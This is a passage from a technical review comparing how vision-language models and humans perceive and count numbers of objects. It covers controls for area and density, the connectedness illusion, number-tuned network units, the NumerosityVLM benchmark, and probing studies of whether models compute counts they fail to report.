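Wick also had the two strongest models count Ts among Ls, and they were right 97% and 99% of the time. Wick concludes that they stay accurate where people would lose count, but no picture had more than four Ts, and Wick did not test people on the task. Jia and colleagues report counting ranges of up to 150, which is better evidence that recent models have no general limit near five.

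### Substitutes for response time

Most human results in visual search are response times. A VLM has no comparable measure, because it does the same amount of computation to produce each token whether the image contains seven dots or seventy. Researchers have tried three substitutes: accuracy, the length of the model's reasoning, and the layer at which an answer can first be read from its activations.

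To compare accuracy, Burden and colleagues limited how long people saw each picture, so that people would make errors too. People had 1.5 seconds to find the largest circle and 3 seconds to find a digit. The experimenters chose these times partly to keep the tasks similarly difficult, and shorter times would presumably have lowered people's scores. We can therefore compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. People were also not restricted to a single glance, since at 26 milliseconds per item, 1.5 seconds would be enough to check dozens of circles.

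Accuracy also depends on how a model guesses. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a digit defined by colour and shape, it chose the bottom-left quarter of the picture 58% of the time, although the target was there in only about a quarter of the trials. When models are almost always right, as the best ones in Wick's search were, their accuracy varies too little for a useful comparison of curves.

Reasoning length avoids this ceiling. Wick counted the tokens models produced before answering. GPT-5.5 used about the same number at every set size when the target had a unique colour. When the target was a combination, it used 5.0 more tokens for each added letter if the target was present and 2.9 more if it was absent. Across conditions, its token counts correlated with people's response times at 0.73. Wick also blurred the pictures to check that the extra tokens didn't just reflect the difficulty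 of reading small letters. GPT-5.5 used more tokens only when the blur was severe.

People show the opposite order, taking more time per item when the target is absent than when it is present. Wick treats this reversal as a sign that models do not search the whole display. In another of Wick's experiments, however, GPT-5.5 looked for a black T among black Ls and used 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the T was absent and 3.8 when it was present. That is the human order, and the ratio of 3.3 is close to the human 2.8. The reversal may therefore depend on the display rather than on a general difference between models and people.

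Token counts measure how much a model writes before it answers, which depends on its training as well as on the difficulty of the picture. A model may write more about a busier image just because there is more to describe. Opus wrote almost nothing and still succeeded, so its flat curve doesn't mean that all searches were equally easy for it. Some companies also hide the reasoning and report only its length. The model writes these tokens after the vision encoder has finished, so their number can't measure how much work the encoder did.

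The third substitute uses measurements from inside the forward pass. Burden and colleagues trained probes on the layers of Llama 3.2 90B and found that the model resolved searches for a unique colour in earlier layers than searches for a combination of features. Searches that combined colour with shape needed the deepest layers. The model performed about equally badly on both kinds of combination, so its accuracy did not reveal this difference.

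However, the model runs through all its layers even if the answer is available early, so a layer number isn't a response time. The layer number also depends on the probe. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe recovered 14% of the binding information from the summary vector, while a probe that could multiply pairs of values recovered 45%. An experimenter with only the linear probe might conclude that binding had barely begun at a layer where much of it was already complete.

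The layer at which a probe can first read the total could still help to separate two of the possible counting mechanisms. If a model adds up all the objects in parallel, this layer should be about the same for three dots as for ten. If it has an internal counter that needs another layer for each item, the total should appear later for ten. But neighbouring large numbers are also harder for a probe to tell apart, so the total could seem to appear later for ten even without a counter. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to choose numbers that the probe can distinguish equally well once the model has finished counting.

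## Separating number from area, density and spacing

Xu and Spelke had to make sure that infants were reacting to the number of dots in a picture, not the amount of ink. Tests of VLMs have the same problem. The dots' spread and density can also mislead, because a larger set of dots either covers a wider region or is packed more tightly.

### Why no display can fix every cue

If all the dots in a picture are the same size, then

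total area = number × area of one dot

An experimenter who compares 8 dots with 16 can't hold both the dot size and the total dot area constant. If the dots stay the same size, the total area doubles. To keep the total area the same, each dot in the 16-dot display must have half the area. Similarly, the average space per dot and the area of the region that the dots occupy can't both stay constant, because the region's area equals the number of dots times the average space per dot. *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* describes each feature of the whole display as a feature of the single item multiplied by the number of items.

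Fixing one visual cue makes another informative about number. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* reports a correlation of −0.89 between the area of each item and the logarithm of number in a set of displays with constant total area. An observer could do well at picking the display with more dots by choosing the one with smaller dots. Total outline length also increases with number in such displays. Halving a dot's area shortens its outline by only 29%, so 16 dots with the same total area as 8 have 41% more outline. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) therefore tests a vision network with one set of pictures that fixes total area and another that fixes total circumference.

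Experimenters can also vary the cues so that none of them predicts the answer. If the more numerous set has more total area on half the trials and less on the other half, an observer who judges by area alone will score 50%. But an observer who uses mostly number and a little area will still score well, and experimenters can't tell from the score how much area contributed.

DeWind and colleagues developed a method in 2015 that measures this contribution. Park describes it in *Flawed stimulus design in additive-area heuristic studies*. The method replaces the correlated cues with three quantities that an experimenter can vary independently: number, size and spacing. Size is the total area of the dots multiplied by the area of one dot. Spacing is the area of the region the dots occupy multiplied by the space per dot. If size stays constant while the number goes from 8 to 16, the total dot area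 rises by 41% and the area of each dot falls by 29%, because both change by the same factor, √2, in opposite directions.

People then see many pairs of displays and choose the one with more dots. A regression estimates how strongly each quantity affects their choices:

P(choose right) = Φ(b₀ + b_N log₂ r_N + b_S log₂ r_S + b_P log₂ r_P)

Here r_N, r_S and r_P are the ratios of number, size and spacing between the right display and the left, and b₀ allows for a preference for one side. If people use only number, b_S and b_P are zero. If they use only total area, b_N and b_S are equal, because log total area is half of log number plus half of log size. If they choose whichever display has smaller dots, b_N and b_S are equal in magnitude but opposite in sign.

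Park applied a version of the model without spacing to data from adults. For adults judging number, b_N was 4.62 and b_S was 0.09. For a different group judging total area, the values were 1.06 and 1.40, which is fairly close to the equal values a perfect judge of area would have. With the number-judgment values and no side bias, people would tell 20 dots from 16 correctly 93% of the time. Making each of the 16 dots 41% larger in area would lower this only to 92%.

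The result also depends on how widely each cue varies during the experiment. Park warns that if number varies by a ratio of 1.3 and area by a ratio of 5, people may become more sensitive to area as the experiment goes on. This shouldn't happen to a VLM that receives each pair in a fresh prompt. The same regression can be used for machines, and *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* applies it to both people and deep networks.

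### Do people sense number at all?

Some psychologists doubt that people perceive number directly. In *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012) asked people to estimate the number of dots in displays where no single visual property predicted the number. The estimates still shifted with the displays' visual properties. Gebuis and Reynvoet argue that people estimate number by combining several visual cues. Leibovich and colleagues (2017) went further, arguing that people start out with a general sense of magnitude and learn to separate number from it.

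Clarke and Beck defended the number sense in 2021, arguing that interference from size doesn't mean people fail to represent number. Similarly, people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, but they can still see the green. Clarke and Beck also claimed that the approximate number system represents fractions such as 3.5 as well as whole numbers. Hecht and colleagues replied that it represents only whole numbers, and that separate processes deal with ratios.

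The regression results favour Clarke and Beck on the main point, since size had almost no influence when adults compared numbers. Brain recordings also support their view. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* describes experiments in which people watched dot displays without being told to attend to number, and their brain responses were more sensitive to number than to any other dimension.

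The two sides disagree less than they seem to, however. Total area divided by the area of one dot is the number of dots, so a visual system that combined these two cues accurately would be computing number. The remaining dispute is whether the system computes number from separate objects or from continuous quantities like these.

### Joining dots with lines

Franconeri and colleagues showed people two displays, with some of the items in one joined by thin lines, and asked which had more items. *Part–whole effects in visual number estimation* reports that people underestimated the joined display even though they were told to ignore the lines. This effect, called the connectedness illusion, makes sense if the visual system first divides a scene into objects and then judges how many there are, because two dots joined by a line look like one object.

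Joining dots with lines adds ink, so an observer who judged number by the amount of ink would give higher estimates. One influential model, which estimates number from the amount of fine detail in an image, would also give higher estimates. *Psychophysical evidence for the number sense* reports that linking 40% of the dots instead made displays of moderate number look 30% less numerous. With 100 dots the reduction was only 15%, perhaps because crowded objects are hard to see separately. If each line joined one pair, counting every pair as a single object would lower the total by only 20%, so grouping may not explain the whole 30%.

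The illusion also occurs when the lines are illusory, created by aligned gaps in the items. In *The Grouping-Induced Numerosity Illusion Is Attention-Dependent*, people underestimated joined displays by about 20%, but by only 7% when a difficult second task divided their attention. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* concludes that the illusion comes from grouping, rather than from joined dots drawing attention away from the rest of the display. *Dogs (canis familiaris) underestimate the quantity of connected items* (Lõoke, Marinelli and colleagues, 2021) reports the illusion in dogs too.

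Nobody seems to have published a test of this illusion on a VLM. The closest benchmark, *Counting Beyond Instances* (2026), has pictures of grapes in bunches, objects tied into bundles and beads on strings. These pictures have two correct counts, one for the groups and one for the individual objects, whereas the illusion has only one correct count and the lines distort the perceived number.

Some evidence comes from two image classifiers, VGG16 and AlexNet. In *Perceptual rather than physical numerosity is encoded*, Yu, Su and colleagues compared responses to joined and separate dots in these networks and in human brain maps. Joining the dots significantly changed which numbers VGG16's units responded to most strongly. They conclude that trained networks, like people, encode the number of perceived objects rather than the physical number of dots.

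A test on a VLM could use three pictures of the same 20 dots: one with no lines, one with four lines joining eight of the dots in pairs, and one with the same four lines in the spaces between dots. If the model treats each joined pair as one object, its answer for the second picture should be 16. If it relies on the amount of ink, its answers should be higher for both pictures with lines than for the one without. If it counts loose lines as objects, its answer for the third picture should be 24. An answer of 20 for every picture would be harder to interpret, because a person who counts carefully would give the same answers.

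### Number-tuned units in brains and networks

Long before anyone tested VLMs, researchers looked for representations of number in brains and simpler image networks. Nieder and colleagues recorded prefrontal neurons in monkeys that were matching sets of dots by number. Some neurons fired most for one number and less for numbers further from it. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* shows one neuron that fired most for six dots when tested with 1 to 30.

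*Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) describes other neurons, in the monkey parietal cortex, whose activity changed steadily as the number of dots increased from 2 to 32. The effect appeared within 100 milliseconds and did not depend on the size, density or colour of the dots. These neurons could supply the input to neurons tuned to particular numbers.

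In 2012, Stoianov and Zorzi found a similar graded code in an artificial network they had trained on 51,200 black-and-white images, each with up to 32 objects. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* explains that the network had no labels and that its only task was to build an internal model of the images. Some of its units came to respond to number and others to size, according to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*. But the training images showed sets of objects, so number was one of the main ways they differed.

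Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, showed 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots to a network trained to classify ordinary photographs. The pictures came in three styles. One had randomly sized and spaced dots, one kept total area and density constant, and one used varied shapes inside an outline of constant area. They called a unit number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers but not between styles, with no significant interaction between the two. Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6%) were number-selective.

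These units looked much like Nieder's neurons. Each had a preferred number, and its tuning curve was symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. A small added network used their responses to judge whether two pictures had the same number of dots, with 81% accuracy. It made more errors when the numbers were close together or large, as people and monkeys do. Nasr and colleagues interpreted this as explaining how a number sense could arise from seeing objects.

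Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) reported number-selective units in an untrained network in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. They made the network by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer of AlexNet. In the same group's full study, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found such units in a network with randomly initialised weights. They traced the tuning to random combinations of units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls as number increases.

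Such a combination can produce a preferred number. Suppose a unit has an excitatory input of 1 − e^(−n/3), which rises quickly with the number of dots n and then levels off, and an inhibitory input of n/30, which grows steadily. Their difference peaks at about seven dots. The unit would look like a detector for seven, although it has learned nothing about seven and its inputs could be tracking edges or dark patches. Finding tuned units in a VLM would therefore not show that the model had learned number, or that it used those units to answer.

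### Doubts about the tuned units

Zhang and Wu (2020) argue in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* that the tuned units were an artefact of using too few pictures. Nasr's team used seven pictures for each combination of number and style. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. With only seven pictures, 12.8% of units in an untrained network counted as number-selective, more than in the trained one.

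The fall to zero shows less than Zhang and Wu suggest. If number had no effect on any unit, only about 1% of units would pass the test for number by chance, so such false positives can't account for all of the original 9.6%. A unit also had to show no significant effect of style, and with more pictures the test can detect even a slight effect. So although no unit responded to number alone, many could still have carried information about it.

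Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, and about 60% of its units still passed the stricter test with 100 pictures per combination. Its accuracy was 95.6% on new pictures like those in training, but dropped to 64.2% when the dot sizes varied 50% more, though the network remained accurate for up to four dots. So it still depended on dot size, even though most of its units appeared to be tuned to number.

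Networks can also classify number without tuned units. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama trained networks on pictures of everyday objects and tested them with 1,000 pictures for each of 16 numbers. A network trained only on number could classify number fairly well, although only 19 of its 37,632 units were selective. One trained only to recognise objects had 147 selective units but could not classify number well. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Chapalain and colleagues in which excluding the selective units made it easier to decode number from an object-trained network. The useful information seems to be spread across many units.

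In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared AlexNet before and after training on photographs. Training made little difference on two measures. The share of number-selective units fell from 7.7% to 5.7%, and the accuracy of a classifier that used the units' activity to judge which of two pictures had more dots rose from 84.5% to 85.4%.

Training mattered more when two quantities conflicted. The classifier had to pick the picture with the larger proportion of white dots when the other picture had more white dots in total. Its accuracy was 49.9% with the untrained network, which is chance, and 60.6% with the trained one. Cho and colleagues then examined twelve networks, including the image encoder of a vision-language model. In all of them, training made the directions that represent number and proportion more distinct from each other.

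They also altered the activations to change the angle between these directions. With a larger angle, removing the information about one quantity impaired the readout of the other less, but the accuracy of a newly trained decoder hardly changed. Therefore, even if a probe accurately decodes number from a network, such as a VLM, the network may not represent number independently of other quantities.

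### NumerosityVLM

NumerosityVLM, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to control these cues in a test of VLMs. It has 10,800 pictures, each showing apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background. Each picture contains 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 objects, with 50 pictures for each combination of number, kind of object and condition.

In the Baseline condition, every object is 50 pixels wide and the positions are random, so total area rises with number. The Size-Incongruent condition keeps total area constant by making objects smaller as their number rises. The Space-Incongruent condition keeps the objects within a boundary of roughly fixed length, so density rises with number. Three further conditions keep the sizes and positions of the Baseline pictures but simplify the objects to coloured silhouettes, then coloured dots, then grey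 dots.

The seven models fell into two groups. The table also shows how well a logarithmic scale fits each model's internal code for written numbers, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Model | Correct | Logarithmic fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78% | 0.93 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71% | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27% | 0.29 |
| CLIP | 20% | 0.17 |
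| InternVL3-1B | 16% | 0.84 |

These scores come from multiple-choice questions with the twelve numbers as options. Fu and colleagues also asked the question without options, but report no scores for this version because some responses were cut off before the number appeared.

The options make large sets much easier. Someone who sees 29 objects only has to tell them from 18 and 46. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would choose correctly 88% of the time, but without options would name 29 exactly 9% of the time. The next table compares the four stronger models with this observer. The last column shows how much noise would produce the models' accuracy if they had a logarithmic scale and always chose the nearest option.

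| Number of objects | Stronger models | Observer with w = 0.15 | Noise implied by the models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 94.9% | 81% | 0.085 |
| 5 to 18 | 85.6% | 81% | 0.13 |
| 29 to 100 | 52.2% | 85% | 0.35 |

These figures change the conclusion about subitizing, because the earlier estimate of these models' noise assumed that they could answer with any number. Accounting for the answer options gives an implied noise of 0.13 for sets of 5 to 18, which predicts only 85% accuracy on sets of one to four. The models did better than this rather than worse. But the implied noise rises again for the largest sets, so the models' errors may grow faster than Weber's law predicts throughout the range, with no break at four.

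Fu and colleagues also report that all the models underestimated sets of more than 50. For sets of 100, every wrong answer option was too low, so any error there is an underestimate and only the result for 74 is informative.

### How much the visual cues mattered

| Condition | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Size-Incongruent | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Space-Incongruent | 77.7% | 20.9% |
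| Silhouettes | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Grey dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

If the models had relied on total area, they should have done worse in the Size-Incongruent condition, which holds it constant. Both groups did better, the weaker one by 12 percentage points. However, the fixed total equals the area of 100 Baseline objects, so a single object is 500 pixels wide, four objects are each 250 pixels wide, and the objects are as small as in the Baseline only when there are 100. The models could have improved because larger objects are easier to see. A model could also infer the number from the size of one object.

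Fixing the boundary made no significant difference in either group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large number of randomly placed objects already covers most of the picture, so the boundary in the Baseline condition gives little information about large numbers.

Accuracy can also fail to reveal bias. If a model gave higher answers when objects were larger, some underestimates would become correct and some correct answers would become overestimates, so average accuracy might not change. A better test would compare the answers themselves across pictures with the same number of objects but different object sizes, or apply DeWind's regression to the models' choices between two pictures.

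The stronger models counted grey dots best and silhouettes worst, so they evidently don't need to recognise objects to count them. The grey-dot result is surprising, because the models that Campbell and colleagues tested counted best when every object had its own colour and shape. But the grey dots kept the varying brightness of the coloured ones, so they were not all identical.

In an analysis of variance, the identity of the model had a partial omega-squared of 0.325, compared with 0.005 for the visual condition and 0.001 for the kind of object. Partial omega-squared estimates the share of the variance a factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside. This result depends partly on the choice of models, which included both one from 2021 and much newer ones. The analysis also left out the number of objects, although the stronger models' accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage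 points between the smallest and largest sets.

InternVL3-1B scored 16% and InternVL3-8B scored 77%, although they belong to the same family and use the same type of vision encoder. Fu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to architecture, but size or training could explain this gap better.

### Where number appears inside the models

In both the stronger and weaker models, the probes found information about number early in the vision encoder, and this information was strong by the encoder's end. In the later layers of the language model, it remained readable in the stronger models but faded in the weaker ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how they turn an internal quantity into an answer, but acknowledge that the probes provide only correlational evidence.

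The benchmark's own controls would have strengthened this conclusion. The probes were trained on the coloured-dot pictures, in which every dot is the same size and total area therefore rises with number, so they could have relied on area alone. Testing the same probes on the Size-Incongruent pictures, where total area is constant, would show whether they use anything besides total area.

To examine how the language models represent written numbers, the researchers gave each one the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100. They then found the direction along which the activations at layer 12 varied most. In the four stronger models, positions along this direction fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one, with an average R² of 0.95 against 0.73. In the weaker models, the averages were 0.43 for the logarithmic scale and 0.34 for the linear one.

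A model may need an orderly code for number words to report what it sees, but such a code is not enough on its own. InternVL3-1B had a fairly good logarithmic fit of 0.84 and still had the lowest accuracy of all seven models. The four stronger models also had generally more capable language models, which could explain both their more orderly codes and their better answers.

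## Counts that can be decoded from activations but are missing from answers

When a VLM receives a picture of eight dots and answers "6", it may have failed to compute the correct count, or it may have computed it and then produced the wrong word. The second possibility is the readout-failure hypothesis. Huang, Qin and colleagues gave an early version of it in *Why Vision Language Models Struggle with Visual Arithmetic?*, arguing that vision encoders usually capture enough information for tasks such as counting, but the language model often fails to decode it. Fu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their probes.

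Most of the evidence comes from probes that recover the right number when the model gives a wrong one. A probe can do this even if the model has not counted anything. The activations might record only whether there is a dot at each place in the picture, and the probe could add these up. The readout-failure hypothesis requires the activations to contain a total, because a model that has not added up the dots has no total to report.

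### Boards with more stones than the training boards

The most detailed argument for the hypothesis is in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), by Pang, Hou and colleagues. They built a small VLM from scratch to control every number in its training data. They first trained its language model to count up to 99 letters in a string. They then trained the whole model to count black stones in pictures of 19×19 Go boards, while continuing the string training. Each board had at most 49 black stones, along with white stones that the model had to ignore.

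After training, the model counted letters perfectly up to 99 and stones perfectly up to 49. With 50 or more stones, its accuracy fell to zero, even though it could write answers such as "75" when counting letters.

Pang and colleagues argue that the model still individuated the stones and represented how many there were. To test individuation, they trained a probe on the encoder's output for boards with up to 49 stones and applied it to fuller boards. The probe recovered the right number up to 120. To test whether the language model represented the quantity, they trained that model to detect whether a board and a string contained the same number of stones and letters, again using boards with at most 49 stones. Its accuracy was above 70% on boards with 50 to 99 stones, where chance was 50%. Past 99 stones it fell to chance, although the paper's introduction gives matching 110 stones to 110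 letters as an example of success.

### The experimenters did the adding

The probe in this experiment takes one visual token at a time and predicts whether that point on the board has a black stone. The experimenters then add up the 361 predictions, so the probe itself does not read a number. Each stone was exactly as wide as one image patch, so no token had to represent parts of two stones. The same procedure would find the right number from the raw pixels of any board, because black stones, white stones and empty points look different.

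The result shows that the encoder represents stones separately even on boards more crowded than any it trained on. That rules out one explanation of the failure, but it doesn't show that any part of the model represents the number 75. Probes were also perfectly accurate at both layers of the language model, but information about a single stone can pass through the layers at that stone's position without contributing to a total.

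The comparison task is better evidence that the model represents a total, because the model itself has to relate the whole board to the whole string. However, a rough total may be enough. If a board has 75 stones and a string has 30 letters, a model can detect the difference even if its estimate is off by ten. The significance of 70% accuracy therefore depends on how different the mismatched pairs were. A model that could only place the number of stones between 65 and 85 would have lost precision before it produced an answer. Still, lost precision alone would not explain an accuracy of zero, since even a rough estimate is sometimes exactly right.

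Pang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the tokens the probe identifies as stones. On boards with up to 49 stones, they blocked the model's attention to between one and five of these tokens. With up to four blocked, the answer almost always fell by exactly that number, and with five it did so about three-quarters of the time. A model that detects objects and sums them should behave this way. But the test covered only boards the model counted correctly, so it can't show why the model miscounts at 50 stones.

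### Answers of 49, 5 and 6

When the model was wrong about fuller boards, it mostly answered 49, gave a small number such as 5 or 6, or wrote nothing. Its errors were not scattered around the true number. Pang and colleagues conclude that it had stopped counting and was falling back on familiar answers.

The fives and sixes may have a simpler explanation. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and its training boards had 0 to 49 stones, so the only correct answer starting with 5 was 5 itself. Given a board with 53 stones, the model might correctly write "5" and then stop. If so, the answer "5" should come mainly from boards with 50 to 59 stones, and "6" from boards with 60 to 69. This would still be a readout failure, and it would even suggest that the model had roughly the right magnitude. But stopping after one digit is a much narrower problem than having no link between seen quantities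 and number words.

Pang and colleagues propose that the model has separate, unconnected representations of number for pictures and for text. To look for evidence, they removed attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, one after another to find which ones the model needed for counting stones and which it needed for counting letters. The two sets of heads did not overlap in 73.6% of 6,400 cases.

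The 73.6% figure could arise by chance, because the language model has only four heads, two in each of its two layers. If each task needed just one head, chosen at random, the two tasks would need different heads 75% of the time. If each task needed two heads, the sets would be completely separate only one time in six, and 73.6% would be well above chance. The argument therefore depends on how many heads each task typically needed. Even completely separate heads could send their results to the same representation of number.

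### The same argument for a large model

To test whether their conclusion applied beyond a toy model, Pang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B on boards with 6 rows of 6 points and up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy declined after five stones and approached zero by 15, while its accuracy at counting letters in strings of 36 stayed above 50%. A probe that estimated the stones point by point gave totals that were off by less than 0.1 on average. In a separate analysis of each layer, probe accuracy was 99.37% at the end of the vision encoder, stayed above 99% for the first 40 layers of the language model, and then fell slightly.

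The paper does not say whether 99.37% is the accuracy for single points or for whole boards. If it is for single points and the errors are independent, the probe gets all 36 points right on

0.9937³⁶ ≈ 80%

of boards. The total would then be off by about 0.2 on average, which is more than the reported gap. So the figure may refer to whole boards, or the two analyses may have used slightly different probes. The gap is informative by itself: if the totals are whole numbers and the average error is below 0.1, at least 90% of them must be right.

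On any of these readings, the probe's totals are far more accurate than the model's answers for boards with many stones. Information about where the stones are clearly reaches the language model. But the experimenters again added up the totals themselves. They also ran the comparison and blocking tests only on the small model.

The other evidence from Qwen3-VL-32B is its pattern of errors. Its answers for stones were widely scattered, while its wrong answers for letters were often off by exactly one. Pang and colleagues take this to mean that the model estimates stones and counts letters. But they told the model to write out a short check before answering, and suggested listing positions for letters and counting each row for pictures. These different procedures could lead to different errors even if the model had a single representation of number. If the model counted row by row, its answer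 also depended on the row counts it wrote down, so it could have failed by misjudging which stones belonged to which row, without ever representing a total that could be decoded.

### Reading the total from one vector

A probe gives better evidence of a total if it can decode the number from a single vector. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, tried this with five VLMs. The pictures showed one to nine shapes on a black background, with each shape in its own square of a nine-by-nine grid. One probe used the vector at the last position, which the model's output layer converts into scores for the next token.

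For LLaVA-OneVision, a linear probe on this vector in the last layer was nearly perfect. The model's own answers, which come from the same vector, were 30 percentage points less accurate. The other models showed a similar pattern, and Alghisi and colleagues conclude that the output layer is the main source of error.

The probes may have memorised layouts instead of learning to recognise number in general. Alghisi and colleagues created 729 layouts and drew each one in 24 versions, using four shapes in six colours. If they split the pictures between training and test sets at random, nearly every layout in a test set also appeared in training with other shapes or colours. Because the vectors have thousands of dimensions, a probe could then learn which number goes with each of the 729 layouts.

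They also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They retrained only the output layer, using different objects in different positions, and then tested the models on the original pictures. Like the probe, the output layer is a linear map from the last vector, but it had to work for new objects and layouts. They repeated the experiment using photographs for both training and testing.

| Model | Shapes, before | Shapes, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
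|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52% | 74% | 67% | 70% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 46% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67% | 81% | 46% | 50% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 75% | 89% | 67% | 74% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65% | 80% | 63% | 66% |
| Average | 61% | 78% | 58% | 62% |

Retraining the output layer corrected many of the wrong answers, which is some of the best evidence for readout failure. A new output layer can't add information about the picture, so the vectors must already have contained enough to correct those answers. But the retrained models were still wrong on 22% of the pictures of shapes, even though probes on the same kind of vector had been nearly perfect, so the probes probably overstated how well these vectors represent number in general.

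With photographs, accuracy rose by only 4.5 points. Readout may be a smaller part of the problem when objects are harder to find, or the 3,000 training photographs, covering 76 kinds of object, may have been too few to train a better output layer.

In PaliGemma 2, a probe on the average of the encoder's vectors was only 51% accurate, but probes inside the language model reached 99%. The language model was evidently doing some of the counting, which also doesn't fit the idea that the encoder has the number and the language model loses it.

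### When pictures are too simple

*Counting Circuits* objects to this whole line of evidence because a linear probe can recover the count from simple synthetic pictures before the model has processed them. If every dot adds the same amount of black, for example, the probe needs only the average darkness. A probe's success at layer 20 may therefore mean only that the first 20 layers preserved information that was already in the picture.

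The objection is strongest for probes on the visual tokens, such as those of Pang and colleagues, and weaker for probes at the last position. Before the first layer, the vector at that position represents the end of the prompt and is the same for every picture, so a probe there could do no better than chance. If a probe succeeds at a later layer, the model's attention must have brought in information from the picture that correlates with number. That information could still be the total coloured area, which in Alghisi and colleagues' pictures rises exactly with number for any one kind of object.

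*Counting Circuits* reports an experiment that removes the shortcut for visual tokens by giving the probe the average of only the tokens that contained objects, without the background. At the input, the average for three identical dots is much the same as the average for eight. The probe's accuracy started low and rose sharply between layers 15 and 23 of the language model. By then, the tokens for the dots also carried information about the total number of dots, which earlier layers must have computed.

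Several other controls would help answer the objection. An experimenter could train the same probe on the raw pixels and on the activations of a copy of the model with random weights, and consider only the accuracy above what these two probes achieve. To rule out area as an explanation, the experimenter could test the probe on Fu and colleagues' Size-Incongruent pictures. All versions of a layout should go into the same set, either training or test.

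These controls also don't remove the probe's training advantage over the model. The probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures of the kind used in the test, while the model is usually tested without such training. Retraining the output layer makes the comparison fairer. Learning a correction from the model's answers alone would take less compute. For example, if a model regularly outputs "6" for eight dots, a table that changes 6 to 8 would improve its accuracy without using any information from its activations.

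### Probes for the truth, the answer and the error

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of probe on the vector at the last position. One predicted the true number of objects, another the number the model would give, and the third whether that answer would be wrong. The paper tested two InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models on pictures of one to nine shapes and on photographs.

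The performance of probes for the true number levelled off in earlier layers than that of probes for the answer, which did best near the final layer. El-Shangiti and colleagues take this to suggest that the model encodes the right count well before it forms an answer. But the true number is a property of the picture, and the model still has to produce the answer, so the true number would probably appear first even if the model never used it.

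For their main argument, El-Shangiti and colleagues compare probes that predict the true count with probes that predict the model's answer. A probe predicts a number from how far the activations lie along certain directions. If the model's answer simply reflected the count in its activations, both kinds of probe should rely on similar directions. The researchers measured this similarity with a score that is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The scores were close to 0 for the nonlinear probes and somewhat higher for the linear ones. The researchers conclude that the model represents the correct count but that this representation only weakly influences its answer.

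A low similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two probes for the same thing would be. Information in a large vector is often available along many directions, so two probes for the true number might also differ if they started from different random weights. The averages also include Qwen3-VL-8B, which was right on 92% of the pictures in one set. Its two probes were trained on almost the same labels, so a low score for them could hardly reflect a conflict between the true number and the model's answer.

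The error probes for InternVL2-1B had an F1 score above 0.9, where F1 combines the share of predicted errors that are real with the share of real errors that are predicted. But the model was wrong on about 74% of the pictures of shapes, so a probe that always predicted an error would get 0.85 if the score treats errors as the thing to detect. A probe can also improve its score by detecting how busy a picture is, because pictures with more objects are both busier and harder to count. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect this of the error probes they trained on the vision encoder, and the same could be true of those in the language model.

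### Steering towards the right answer

To test whether the probe's directions affect the model's answers, El-Shangiti and colleagues steered InternVL2-1B. For each picture, they took the probe's direction for the true number, subtracted its direction for the number the model had given, and added a multiple of the result to the activations. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on shapes that varied in colour and form, and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets. Steering with random directions did not improve accuracy.

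The experimenters needed the correct answer to choose each direction, so they were in effect giving the model the answer. The experiment shows that changes along these directions can affect the output, but not that the model was already using those directions, or that it had the right count and was failing to express it. Even with this help, the model was wrong on more than half of the pictures.

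The direction for another wrong number would be a better control than a random direction. Suppose there are seven objects and the model answers "5". The experimenter could push the activations towards 7 on some runs and towards 3 on others, with the same strength. If the model already has evidence for seven, the push towards 7 should succeed more easily. If both pushes work equally well, the direction only controls which number the model outputs.

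El-Shangiti and colleagues also used the error probes to improve the models' answers. When a probe predicted an error, they repeated the question, told the model that its answer was "definitely wrong" and asked for the correct count. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average. The largest gain was for InternVL2-4B, from 34.6% to 50.2%.

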